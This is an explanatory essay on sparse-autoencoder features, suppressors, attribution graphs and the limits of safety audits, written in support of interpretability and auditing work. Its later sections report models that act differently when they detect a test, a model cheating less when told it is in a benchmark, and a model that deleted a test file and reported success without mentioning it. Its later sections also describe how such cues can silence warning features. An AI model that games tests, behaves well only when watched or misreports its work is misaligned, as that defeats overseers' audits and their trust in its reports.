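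GPT-4.1-mini had not just copied the examples either. A new text and an activating example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.7 per cent of pairs of activating examples. Human judgement is limited here because the people saw the same activating examples as GPT-4.1-mini. If a suppressor appears in none of those examples, a person cannot know that its presence in a new text matters.

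Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. In a family of SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. For SAEs of the same size, it was slightly higher when more features could be active at once. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to avoid problems with large dictionaries.

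The filters complicate these comparisons because they removed 51 per cent of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 per cent from those with a million, so the remaining features are not equally representative. The decline persisted after Tian and colleagues accounted for how often features activate, but nobody knows how sensitive the excluded features are. Most were rare or depended on longer passages, and an investigator looking for unusual behaviour might care about these features.

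A low sensitivity score shows that the usual description of a feature is incomplete, but it does not identify a suppressor. The inactive texts might lack something subtle that the feature requires, or the activation might fall just below the SAE's threshold. An investigator could generate many more texts, compare those that activate the feature with those that do not, and then edit activating texts to test any difference. Tian and colleagues suggest using generated text to study the boundary between activating and inactive inputs more closely.

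A high score is weak evidence that a feature has no suppressor. None of the 15 examples for the drug-dose feature would mention a prescription, so the new texts probably would not either. Even if each new text had a 10 per cent chance of mentioning one, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten did, and the feature would then score a perfect 1. If each text had a 1 per cent chance, the chance that none did would be 90 per cent. The examples that GPT-4.1-mini imitates are also too short to include a prescription mentioned 50 tokens before the request.

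The method also depends on the generator. The model that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained is given a feature's direction but no examples. For 6.5 per cent of features, none of its 64 texts activated the feature, although a language model given passages from ordinary text could write some that did. It failed most often on rare features and on features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables. If a feature stays inactive on every text from a generator, the generator may be the cause.

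### A hole that comes from SAE training

Feature absorption is one well-understood cause of low sensitivity. It explains why the "starts with S" feature examined by Chanin and colleagues is inactive on "short", which has its own feature. To see why training causes this, let s be the direction in the model's activations that represents "starts with S", and t the direction for the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles. A word such as "snake" then contributes s, while "short" contributes s + t because it also starts with S.

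An SAE can represent "short" exactly, either with separate features for s and t or with a single feature for the combined direction (s + t)/√2.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature on "snake" | 1 | 1 |
| "Starts with S" feature on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reproduce the model's activations perfectly. But SAE training penalises either the number of active features or their total activation, and absorption lowers both. To keep the first feature inactive on "short", the SAE can give it the weights w = s − t. The feature's weighted sum is then w · s = 1 on "snake" and w · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

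The presence of t fits the definition of a suppressor for this SAE feature, and it acts through a negative weight in the SAE. But the language model itself has not suppressed the information that "short" starts with S. The SAE reads the model's activations without changing them, and they still contain s at full strength.

The toy experiment with four signals supports this explanation, because the hole did not appear when the signals occurred independently. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss when one signal occurs only alongside another.

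In the real language model, a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a word's first letter from the model's activations) correctly classified "short", so the activations contained the first-letter information. The "short" feature's direction aligned with the probe's S direction only about a fifth as closely as the main S feature's did. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information.

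They then tested whether the model used that information. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After they removed the S component from the "short" feature, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the S information that the feature carried.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. It was more common in SAEs that had more features or allowed fewer features to be active at once. Low sensitivity follows the same pattern, so absorption may explain part of it, but nobody has measured how much. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect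 than the rest. It also can't detect absorption in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token.

Absorption resembles preemption in language learning, so an investigator can look for it by comparing two features' activating examples. Kim and colleagues' tool supports this comparison by showing pairs of features with similar directions. In one pair, both features activated on tokens that start with "sta". Either feature might look sensible from its own examples, but a researcher who sees both lists has reason to ask why one concept needs two features and where the boundary between them lies.

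For the drug-dose feature, a probe could help distinguish absorption from suppression inside the model. The investigator would train it on the model's activations to detect dose requests, including some that mention a prescription. If the probe still detects those requests when the feature is inactive, the model has kept the information and the SAE's feature has missed it. This alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, so Chanin and colleagues also changed the activations and measured the effect. If the probe fails, the model may have suppressed the information itself, and the investigator would have to trace the connections that lead to the feature to find out how.

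The drug-dose feature would be unreliable for detecting dose requests in either case, but the remedy would depend on the cause. If a feature for prescribed medicines had absorbed the missing cases, monitoring both features would recover them but also produce some false positives. If the model no longer represented these texts as dose requests at that layer, adding more features from the same SAE might not help, and the investigator would have to look elsewhere in the model.

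## Finding suppressors in weights and circuits

A feature's activation depends on the connections leading to it, some of which are negative. An investigator can find these negative connections in the network's weights before running any text, and treat whatever is at the other end of each as a possible suppressor. This helps with the hardest part of querying a network, thinking of the right cue to test. However, a large language model contains an enormous number of negative connections, and many never affect its output.

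### Calculating the weight between two features

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers read.

A transcoder is a network that researchers train to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features out of a large dictionary. An SAE only rewrites the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation, so researchers can follow how features in one layer affect features in later layers. Each feature has an encoder, the weights with which it reads the residual stream, and a decoder, the numbers it adds to the residual stream when it is active. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the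 direct effect of an earlier feature B on a later feature A as

activation of B × (decoder of B · encoder of A)

The part in brackets is the same for every input. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it as a single number.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the drug-dose feature has encoder (2, −1) and constant −1. Each earlier feature's virtual weight is the dot product of its decoder with this encoder.

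| Earlier feature | Decoder | Calculation | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose question | (1, −1) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) | 3 |
| Prescription | (−1, 2) | 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 | −4 |
| Chess moves | (−2, 1) | 2 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 | −5 |

Someone who reads the −4 can identify the prescription feature as a candidate suppressor without seeing any dose requests. They can then read that feature's own activating examples to find out what it represents. Activating examples can therefore help identify a suppressor, if the investigator knows which other feature's examples to read.

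These virtual weights cover only effects within one token. A prescription mentioned earlier in a text has to reach the dose request through attention layers, so its effect also depends on how attention moves information in that text. Ameisen and colleagues include these paths in an attribution graph, a diagram of the model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each edge from a feature is that feature's activation multiplied by its weight on the target. The method holds attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt, so a feature's incoming edges and constants add up to its total before the threshold. If the dose-question feature has an activation of 1 and the prescription feature has an activation of 0.5, their edges into the drug-dose feature are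 3 and −2. With the constant of −1, the total is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the drug-dose feature stays inactive.

### The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs and a transcoder with 30 million features to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions and declines others.

The first example used a name the model had no information about. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, the model produced "pickleball", a sensible guess because the name of a sport usually follows those words. In a chat, it generated an apology for finding no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Developers train chat models to respond this way instead of guessing.

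In the graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features received input directly from features that are active in almost any chat with an assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they are active by default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the "can't answer" features further, and also seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared.

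If so, something has to turn these features off when the model does know the answer. The researchers suspected features that represent familiar people and topics, so they made a second graph for the same question about Michael Jordan, which the model answered with "Basketball". All the "can't answer" features were inactive or less active than in the first graph. Michael Jordan features had activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which had negative edges to the "can't answer" features.

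They then changed the features' activations:

- Increasing the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
- Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" in place of the sport.
- Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, which the researchers had not expected.

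The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations, in which a model presents false statements as fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it answered that it could not confidently name a paper. None of the "known answer" features found earlier was active on the Batson question, and activating them made the model invent an answer. On the Karpathy question, several of the familiarity features were weakly active. Inhibiting them strongly raised the "can't answer" features and eventually led to a refusal. The familiar name had apparently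 suppressed the model's default response, although the model did not have the answer.

The "can't answer" features seem to be active from the start, and recognizing something turns them off. Their activating examples show an assistant questioning a premise or saying that it lacks information. "The assistant can't answer" describes those passages well, but it suggests that the model activates the features only after detecting a gap in its knowledge. The description is also too broad, because it covers the Karpathy question, which the model couldn't answer correctly even though the familiar name had suppressed the features.

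### Suppressed features that the graph leaves out

The researchers found this circuit because they already suspected that familiar names mattered. On an average token, about 235 of the transcoder's 30 million features were active. Attribution graphs include only active features by default, so if the "can't answer" features are fully suppressed, the graph for a hallucinated answer doesn't contain them.

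Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An investigator can add an inactive feature to the graph, but only after guessing that it might be important. This loses one of the method's main advantages, being able to explore a graph without a hypothesis. The graphs in a later paper, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), also contain only active features.

Paired prompts narrow the search. The investigator writes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a name is familiar, and studies the features that are active on at least one of them. For the drug-dose feature, the pair would be a dose request with and without a prescription. The feature would be active on the request without a prescription. A graph for the other request would show the negative edge from the prescription feature if it included the inactive drug-dose feature. But the investigator would have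 to think of prescriptions first to write this pair.

Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility of a search that might not need a hypothesis. The investigator would remove active features one at a time and look for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active. For direct effects, the calculation would be simple. If an inactive feature's total is h and one of its incoming edges is e, removing the source of that edge changes the total to h − e. For example, when a dose request mentions a prescription and both earlier features have an activation of 1, the drug-dose feature's total is −2 and its edge from the prescription feature is −4. Removing the prescription feature changes the total to −2 − (−4) = 2, so the drug-dose feature would become active.

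The search would miss features held off by two suppressors when either one is enough. Suppose naming a pharmacy also subtracts 4, and a request mentions both a pharmacy and a prescription. The total is then −6, and removing either source leaves it at −2. Some features that a single ablation would activate might also have little to do with the model's response, so the investigator would still have to sort through the results.

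Graphs that hold attention patterns fixed also miss suppression that works by changing attention. If mentioning a prescription made the model attend less to the dose question, the drug-dose feature could become inactive without receiving any negative edge. A graph shows how much information attention moved, but not why. Graphs can also fail for other reasons, and Lindsey and colleagues say that theirs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

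Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. They trace a feature's total before the ReLU, so the method also works when the feature is inactive. But each graph explains one chosen feature and can take about 40 minutes to build on a high-end chip, so making one for every inactive feature would be impractical.

### Interference between features

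Reading the weights directly would avoid the problem of inactive features, because a virtual weight exists whether or not either feature is active. But many virtual weights have no useful function. They result from superposition, because features share the residual stream as well as neurons. The residual stream in the worked example has two dimensions but has to carry at least three features. At most two directions can be at right angles, so some features must overlap. Changing one feature's decoder to improve one connection can therefore change others too.

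Researchers call the unwanted connections interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give two definitions in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the network had enough room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not make the network perform worse.

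Large interference weights are not necessarily rare. In one toy model, 128 features shared 16 dimensions, and the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Another toy model had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets were never active together. The weights between sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative.

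This makes suppressors hard to identify, because a strong negative weight may connect a feature to a cue that regularly suppresses it or to one that never appears with it. The −5 for chess moves in the worked example could be the latter. If no training text combined chess moves with a dose request, the weight never changed the feature's activation during training, so there was no training signal to correct it.

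An interference weight can still suppress a feature on an unusual input. If someone pastes chess moves into a dose request, the total becomes 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and the drug-dose feature does not activate, so chess moves meet the definition of a suppressor. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore such weights, but say they are not fully convinced. I would not ignore them when checking whether an alarm can be silenced.

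### Why co-occurrence filters discard strong suppressors

A common way to remove interference is to check whether two features are ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues define a score for the connection from a source to a target as

score = weight × average(source activation × target activation) / average(target activation)

Ranking connections this way made many more of them interpretable. One feature in a small model promoted the names of games. For that feature, the ranking kept a sensible connection to ultimate frisbee and removed many unrelated ones.

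The score works badly for suppression. Suppose that, of 100 dose requests, ten mention a prescription and another ten name a pharmacy. The prescription feature's weight to the drug-dose feature is −4, and the pharmacy feature's is −1 in this version of the example. Each of these earlier features has an activation of 1 when its cue is present. The drug-dose feature's activation is then 2 on the 80 plain requests, 1 on those that name a pharmacy and 0 on those that mention a prescription.

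| Source | Weight | Dose requests that contain it | Drug-dose activation there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | −1 | 10 | 1 | −0.06 |
| Prescription | −4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess moves | −5 | 0 | none to measure | 0 |

The pharmacy keeps a small score because it only weakens the feature, but the prescription scores zero because the feature is never active when the prescription is present. The chess moves also score zero, because they never occur in a dose request, so the filter treats them the same as the prescription. Ameisen and colleagues recognize that filters based on co-occurrence will miss cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating. Such filters leave out the inputs on which suppression succeeds, as do lists of activating examples.

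### Measuring what a weight switches off

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use a score that gives credit for suppression. For weights that lead to a feature, they calculate how the feature's activation would change if the weight were absent, including whether it would switch on:

change = current activation − activation without the weight

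When a dose request mentions a prescription, the drug-dose feature's activation is 0. Without the prescription weight of −4, it would be 2, so the change is −2. On a text about chess with no dose request, the total is −6 with the chess weight and −1 without it, so the activation is 0 either way and the change is 0. This score distinguishes the prescription weight from the chess weight, but only if the data include dose requests that mention a prescription.

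Turner and colleagues decide whether a weight matters by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much it affects the model's predictions. They separately measure its helpfulness, which is how much removing it worsens the predictions on average. They tested both measures on a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, which expands to about 331 million virtual weights.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token was pure interference. It favoured "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text, so the weight could only make predictions worse. It was about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN".

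The method also identified real suppression. One feature was active on line breaks in program code, especially in repeated declarations, and only weakly active on some other whitespace. Its direct weight from the line-break token was small, but its most negative weights were from other whitespace tokens. Line breaks and other whitespace received similar input through attention from nearby code, such as the word "public". Because of the negative weights, the other whitespace tokens needed much more of this input to activate the feature. The strongest examples alone would show line breaks in code, but not that other whitespace receives similar input or that the negative weights cancel it.

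Ranking by effectiveness brought these negative weights near the top, but it did not make the whole model simple. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights while raising the loss by only about 0.01 nats per token, which made the correct next token roughly 1 per cent less probable. But about half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, so tens of millions of useful connections would remain even in this tiny model. Helpfulness also takes a lot of compute to calculate, and the researchers say that neither measure scales well to the largest models.

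*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports progress in the toy setting. Its learned method ranked weights, including the interference weights, by how helpful they were, and keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the complete model. But the toy model is far simpler than a language model, and a helpful weight isn't necessarily a suppressor.

### Descriptions from weights

WeightLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, uses a model's weights to describe features automatically. It looks for tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to the target feature, then runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. It doesn't need a text dataset or a language model to write the descriptions. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that its descriptions are as good as or better than those from existing methods for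 features that don't depend on context.

The final check improves the list of triggers but removes every suppressor, since a suppressor doesn't activate the feature. WeightLens also assumes that a feature should activate on its characteristic tokens in any context, which is false for a feature with exceptions. The other method, CircuitLens, accounts for context by tracing what contributed to each activation, but it starts from 100 activating examples, so it can't trace cases where the feature is completely suppressed. WeightLens could be adapted to find suppressors by also taking the strongest negative connections and adding each candidate to a text that already activates the feature.

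### SAEs with negative activations

Another approach is to let an activation be negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE whose features are positive when the model's activations point one way, negative when they point the opposite way, and zero in between. If the drug-dose unit worked like this, with totals between −1.5 and 1.5 set to zero, it would give these results:

| Text | Total | Ordinary ReLU | Signed activation |
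|---|---|---|---|
| Dose request | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dose request with a prescription | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bread recipe | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prescription without a dose request | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The suppressed dose request no longer looks like the bread recipe, and anyone collecting the most negative examples would see prescriptions. But slightly weaker suppression would remove this difference. If the prescription subtracted 3 instead of 4, the suppressed request's total would be −1, back in the zero range. As with totals before the ReLU, a negative activation doesn't show that a trigger was present.

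The researchers tested signed SAEs on activations from three places in each of two language models. With half as many features as an ordinary gated SAE, the signed version reconstructed activations at least as well in three of the six cases and almost as well in the others. It also had far fewer features that never activated. These results show that allowing negative activations can reduce the number of features an SAE needs, but they provide little evidence about whether negative activations reveal suppressors.

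A blinded audit was less encouraging because the two sides of a signed feature rarely represented nameable opposites. An investigator who knew what made a feature positive usually couldn't assume that its natural opposite would make it negative. Yet changing a single signed feature in either direction had opposite effects on the model, while changing a pair of supposedly opposite features from an ordinary SAE did not. Signed features may therefore be more useful for controlling a model than for describing what suppresses them.

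### From a negative weight to a restored feature

Calculating a negative weight proves that the connection exists. It takes separate evidence to show that the connection matters on real inputs, since the two features may never be active together. It takes further evidence to show that removing the source would restore the suppressed feature on a particular input. In the worked example, the chess weight exists but never matters in ordinary text. The prescription weight matters on ordinary dose requests, but removing the prescription from a request that also names a pharmacy may leave the feature inactive if the pharmacy is also enough to suppress it. A failed restoration therefore doesn't show that the source has no effect.

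Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, similarly grade evidence about features and require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour for the strongest claims. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the model's activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Within those layers, the effects on other features must match the graph's direct edges because the calculation allows no other effects, so seeing a suppressed feature rise there would not independently test those edges. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as the eventual refusal on the Karpathy question.

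Mazur and colleagues tested a suppressor in this way. In the graph for a cat feature, they found negative edges from a feature that was most active on the word "dog". They suspected that it kept cats out of pictures of dogs, and tried to reverse its effect in 36 generated images for each intervention:

| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Reverse the suppressor | No cats |
| Dog | Reverse the dog features | Dog gone in 29 images, cat in 1 |
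| Dog | Reverse both, less strongly | Cat in 13 images |

Reversing the suppressor alone produced no cats because other features still represented the dog. Reversing it while also changing the dog features produced many more cats than changing the dog features alone. This supports the idea that the suppressor helps exclude cats, but Mazur and colleagues note that the strength of the changes also differed between these conditions.

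The interventions also did more than remove the suppressor. Multiplying its activation by −30 or −60 turned its negative contribution to the cat feature into a much larger positive one, so the new cats could come from that positive contribution rather than from removing the suppression. To test directly whether removing suppression restores the cat feature, a researcher could set the suppressor to zero on a dog prompt and measure the cat feature, first with the dog features unchanged and then with them reduced by a fixed amount.

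## Auditing behaviour that depends on a missing cue

Before releasing a model, developers run it through test scenarios and record what it does. They can also watch features that serve as warnings, such as one that activates on harmful requests. If the model behaves well and no warning feature activates, they have some reason to think it is safe. A suppressor can make this conclusion wrong in two ways.

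### Silenced warnings and hidden behaviour

One error is a silenced warning, in which the feature that should detect a problem stays inactive when the problem occurs. Suppose a hospital uses the drug-dose feature to send every dose question to a pharmacist. Auditors test the feature on hundreds of dose questions that don't mention a prescription, and it activates every time. Later, a patient asks about a dose and mentions that a doctor prescribed the drug. The feature stays at zero, so the question never reaches a pharmacist. A coloured patch could suppress the skin-lesion classifier's "malignant" output in the same way.

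The other error is hidden behaviour, where the model behaves well because the audit contains a suppressor. Suppose a feature leads a coding model to fake its test results, and any sign that a task is a benchmark suppresses the feature. If every audit task contains such a sign, the feature never activates during the audit and the model never fakes a result. The auditors have no activating example to inspect and may not learn that the feature exists.

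Unlike an auditor looking for silenced warnings, who can add cues to plenty of activating examples to find one that silences the warning, an auditor looking for hidden behaviour has no activating examples and needs to find a cue whose removal reveals the behaviour.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that no finite set of behavioural tests can identify how a model will act if its actions depend on information that correlates with being tested. Regularities in how testers word their prompts are enough, even if they don't prove that a test is under way. An audit can miss bad behaviour whether the model has merely overfitted to such regularities or acts on different objectives inside and outside tests.

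### What zero activations rule out

If auditors run 3,000 independent prompts and a feature activates on none of them, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it activates on no more than about 0.1 per cent of such prompts. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no activations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. For n prompts, the upper limit at the same confidence level is roughly 3/n.

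The limit applies only to prompts from the same distribution as those used to calculate it. If a cue fully suppresses the feature, only prompts without the cue could have activated it, so only those prompts can be used to limit how often the feature activates without it.

| Prompts without the cue, out of 3,000 | Highest rate without the cue that fits zero activations |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
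| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the feature could activate on every prompt without the cue, and the audit would give the same results. Running another 3,000 prompts with the cue would not show whether it does.

The prompts must also be independent. If auditors write 100 templates and make 30 versions of each, and all versions of a template produce the same behaviour, they effectively have 100 prompts and a limit of about 3 per cent.

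The limit is even weaker if something suppresses the warning feature. If the feature activates on only half the cases of some behaviour, finding no warnings in 3,000 prompts limits the behaviour's rate to about 0.2 per cent of prompts. If a suppressor is present in every case, finding no warnings sets no limit on the rate.

Real audits are about this size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenarios. (A system card is the test report a developer publishes with a model.) If a behaviour occurred in one investigation in 10,000, even 4,100 independent investigations would have a 66 per cent chance of missing it.

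Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of investigations, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. It also lists differences between its scenarios and real use. For example, most of the scenarios are in English, and flaws in the simulated computers can reveal that they are simulated. More investigations of the same kind would help characterise rarer behaviours but would not correct these differences.

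### Warnings that stay silent

A warning feature for harmful requests could miss many of them if it has the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in some well-described features.

Adding one sentence to a model's instructions can almost eliminate a behaviour in a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to show a problem. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) produces a marker in its output more often when the prompt looks like an evaluation. The marker became more frequent when the researchers added a sentence to the model's standing instructions calling the situation an evaluation. A sentence saying that it was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero in every dataset. Saying that the model was in deployment, meaning ordinary use, had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also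 evaluate a model in deployment.

If auditors used this marker to detect when the model represents its situation as a test, they would need to try both sentences, because the one about deployment suppresses the marker only weakly and the other suppresses it strongly. The marker should disappear if a sentence stops the model from representing the situation as a test. It has failed only if the model still represents the situation that way, which auditors would have to check in the model's activations.

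*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, in experiments on openly available models, rewriting prompts disrupted a model's answers but not the distinction in its activations between tests and ordinary use. A probe trained on the original prompts still ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one at least 98 per cent of the time.

Auditors may also lack a feature for the thing they want to detect. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task in which the model deleted a test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic's researchers used an activation verbalizer, which turns a model's activations into short plain-language descriptions. The descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of tokens, although the model's own text never mentioned grading. The researchers found no SAE feature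 for awareness of a grader, and suspect that their SAEs were too small to have learned one.

Someone monitoring only SAE features would therefore have seen no sign of this awareness. However, the verbalizer may have been wrong, and the researchers did not test whether the apparent awareness influenced the model's behaviour.

### Behaviour that changes when a test cue is missing

Hua and colleagues built a model organism for hidden behaviour in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a language model on documents that described it as writing type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are notes in a program about the kinds of value it uses. The documents also presented a particular cue as proof that the model was being evaluated. After further training, the model wrote type hints more often in evaluations than in deployment.

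Leaving out type hints is harmless, but here it stands in for bad behaviour that a test cue suppresses. Auditors could reveal the behaviour by removing the cue, but Hua and colleagues showed that it can also be revealed with the cue in place by steering the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites this result as evidence that the internal representation controls the behaviour. Hua and colleagues took the direction from the model before its special training, so auditors could find it without knowing about the type hints. But they deliberately trained the model to depend on the cue, so the experiment can't show how often such dependence arises by accident.

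A test of a released model suggests that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Some prompts began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
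| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An audit with the line in every prompt would seriously underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats, though 100 runs would still reveal about seven cases. The same proportional drop could cause an audit to miss a rarer behaviour completely. If a behaviour occurred in 0.34 per cent of runs without the line and 0.07 per cent with it, an audit of 3,000 runs would have a 12 per cent chance of finding no cases if every prompt included the line, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance if none did.

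These results are tentative, as peralice says. They come from one obvious temptation and one added line, which peralice chose because it was the most informative change in earlier tests. They also describe the model's behaviour and don't identify a feature that the line suppresses.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. It is called verbalized if the model's text mentions a test, and unverbalized if only its activations show it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

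Anthropic measured both kinds of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, after excluding audit scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0 per cent of the model's turns, unclear signs in 9.4 per cent, and awareness in 7.6 per cent, most of it unverbalized. In about 2,700 turns from coding sessions inside the company, the rate of awareness was about 0.3 per cent. Anthropic notes that this rate might be higher in real situations with higher stakes.

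These figures would be fairly reassuring if the readings were accurate and only recognising a test suppressed bad behaviour, because most of the audit could still reveal that behaviour. But awareness was most common in certain scenarios where auditors would particularly want to know how the model normally behaves, including those that threatened it with shutdown or gave it a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between these scenarios and the others. It also found that a separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

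Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model verbalized awareness of being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. Its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but the effects on behaviour were modest.

The rate rose again in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness on 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that readings of the model's activations connect the awareness to a concrete choice. These figures are shares of whole transcripts, so we can't compare them with the Mythos Preview figure, which is a share of turns.

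cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious omission, because a reader who knows only the 43 per cent can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

The choice of transcripts can also hide the problem. When Anthropic looked for differences between Mythos 5.1's activations and its words, it searched transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In some, the model recognised a test and misbehaved anyway. But if recognising a test had prevented the misbehaviour, monitoring would have been less likely to flag the transcript.

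Developers acknowledge the general problem. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026 to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

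### Suppressing the awareness itself

Auditors can try to remove a test cue's effect inside the model. Anthropic did this in four steps with an early version of Mythos Preview.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether an agent recognises a test.
2. Subtract the model's activations on one side from those on the other to get a direction. Anthropic made three, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed.
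3. Subtract a direction from the model's activations during the audit. The strength was about the highest that did not often cause garbled or unusual output.
4. Repeat with control directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

Inhibiting each of the three directions reduced verbalized awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with users' harmful requests increased the most. Unprompted deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of the two earlier, unsteered models Anthropic used for comparison.

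Anthropic had found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.6 and offered two explanations, which the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests, which would be hidden behaviour. Or it may use suspicion of a test to recognise misuse, and the same suspicion would then protect it in real use. The commentary suggests that the second explanation should not be very difficult to test. Auditors could check whether the representation of a test is also active on real attempts at misuse.

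A third explanation is that the direction overlaps with the model's representation of refusal, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* warns. Subtracting the direction would then weaken refusals even if awareness had no effect on them. The control directions can't rule this out, because trains have nothing to do with refusal. Cooperation with misuse rose most, which is consistent with such an overlap but also with the other explanations.

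Steering can also understate the effect of awareness. According to the commentary, steering Opus 4.6 reduced verbalized awareness but did not always have much effect on unverbalized awareness. If the model still represented the situation as a test, some of the behaviour that awareness suppresses would have remained hidden.

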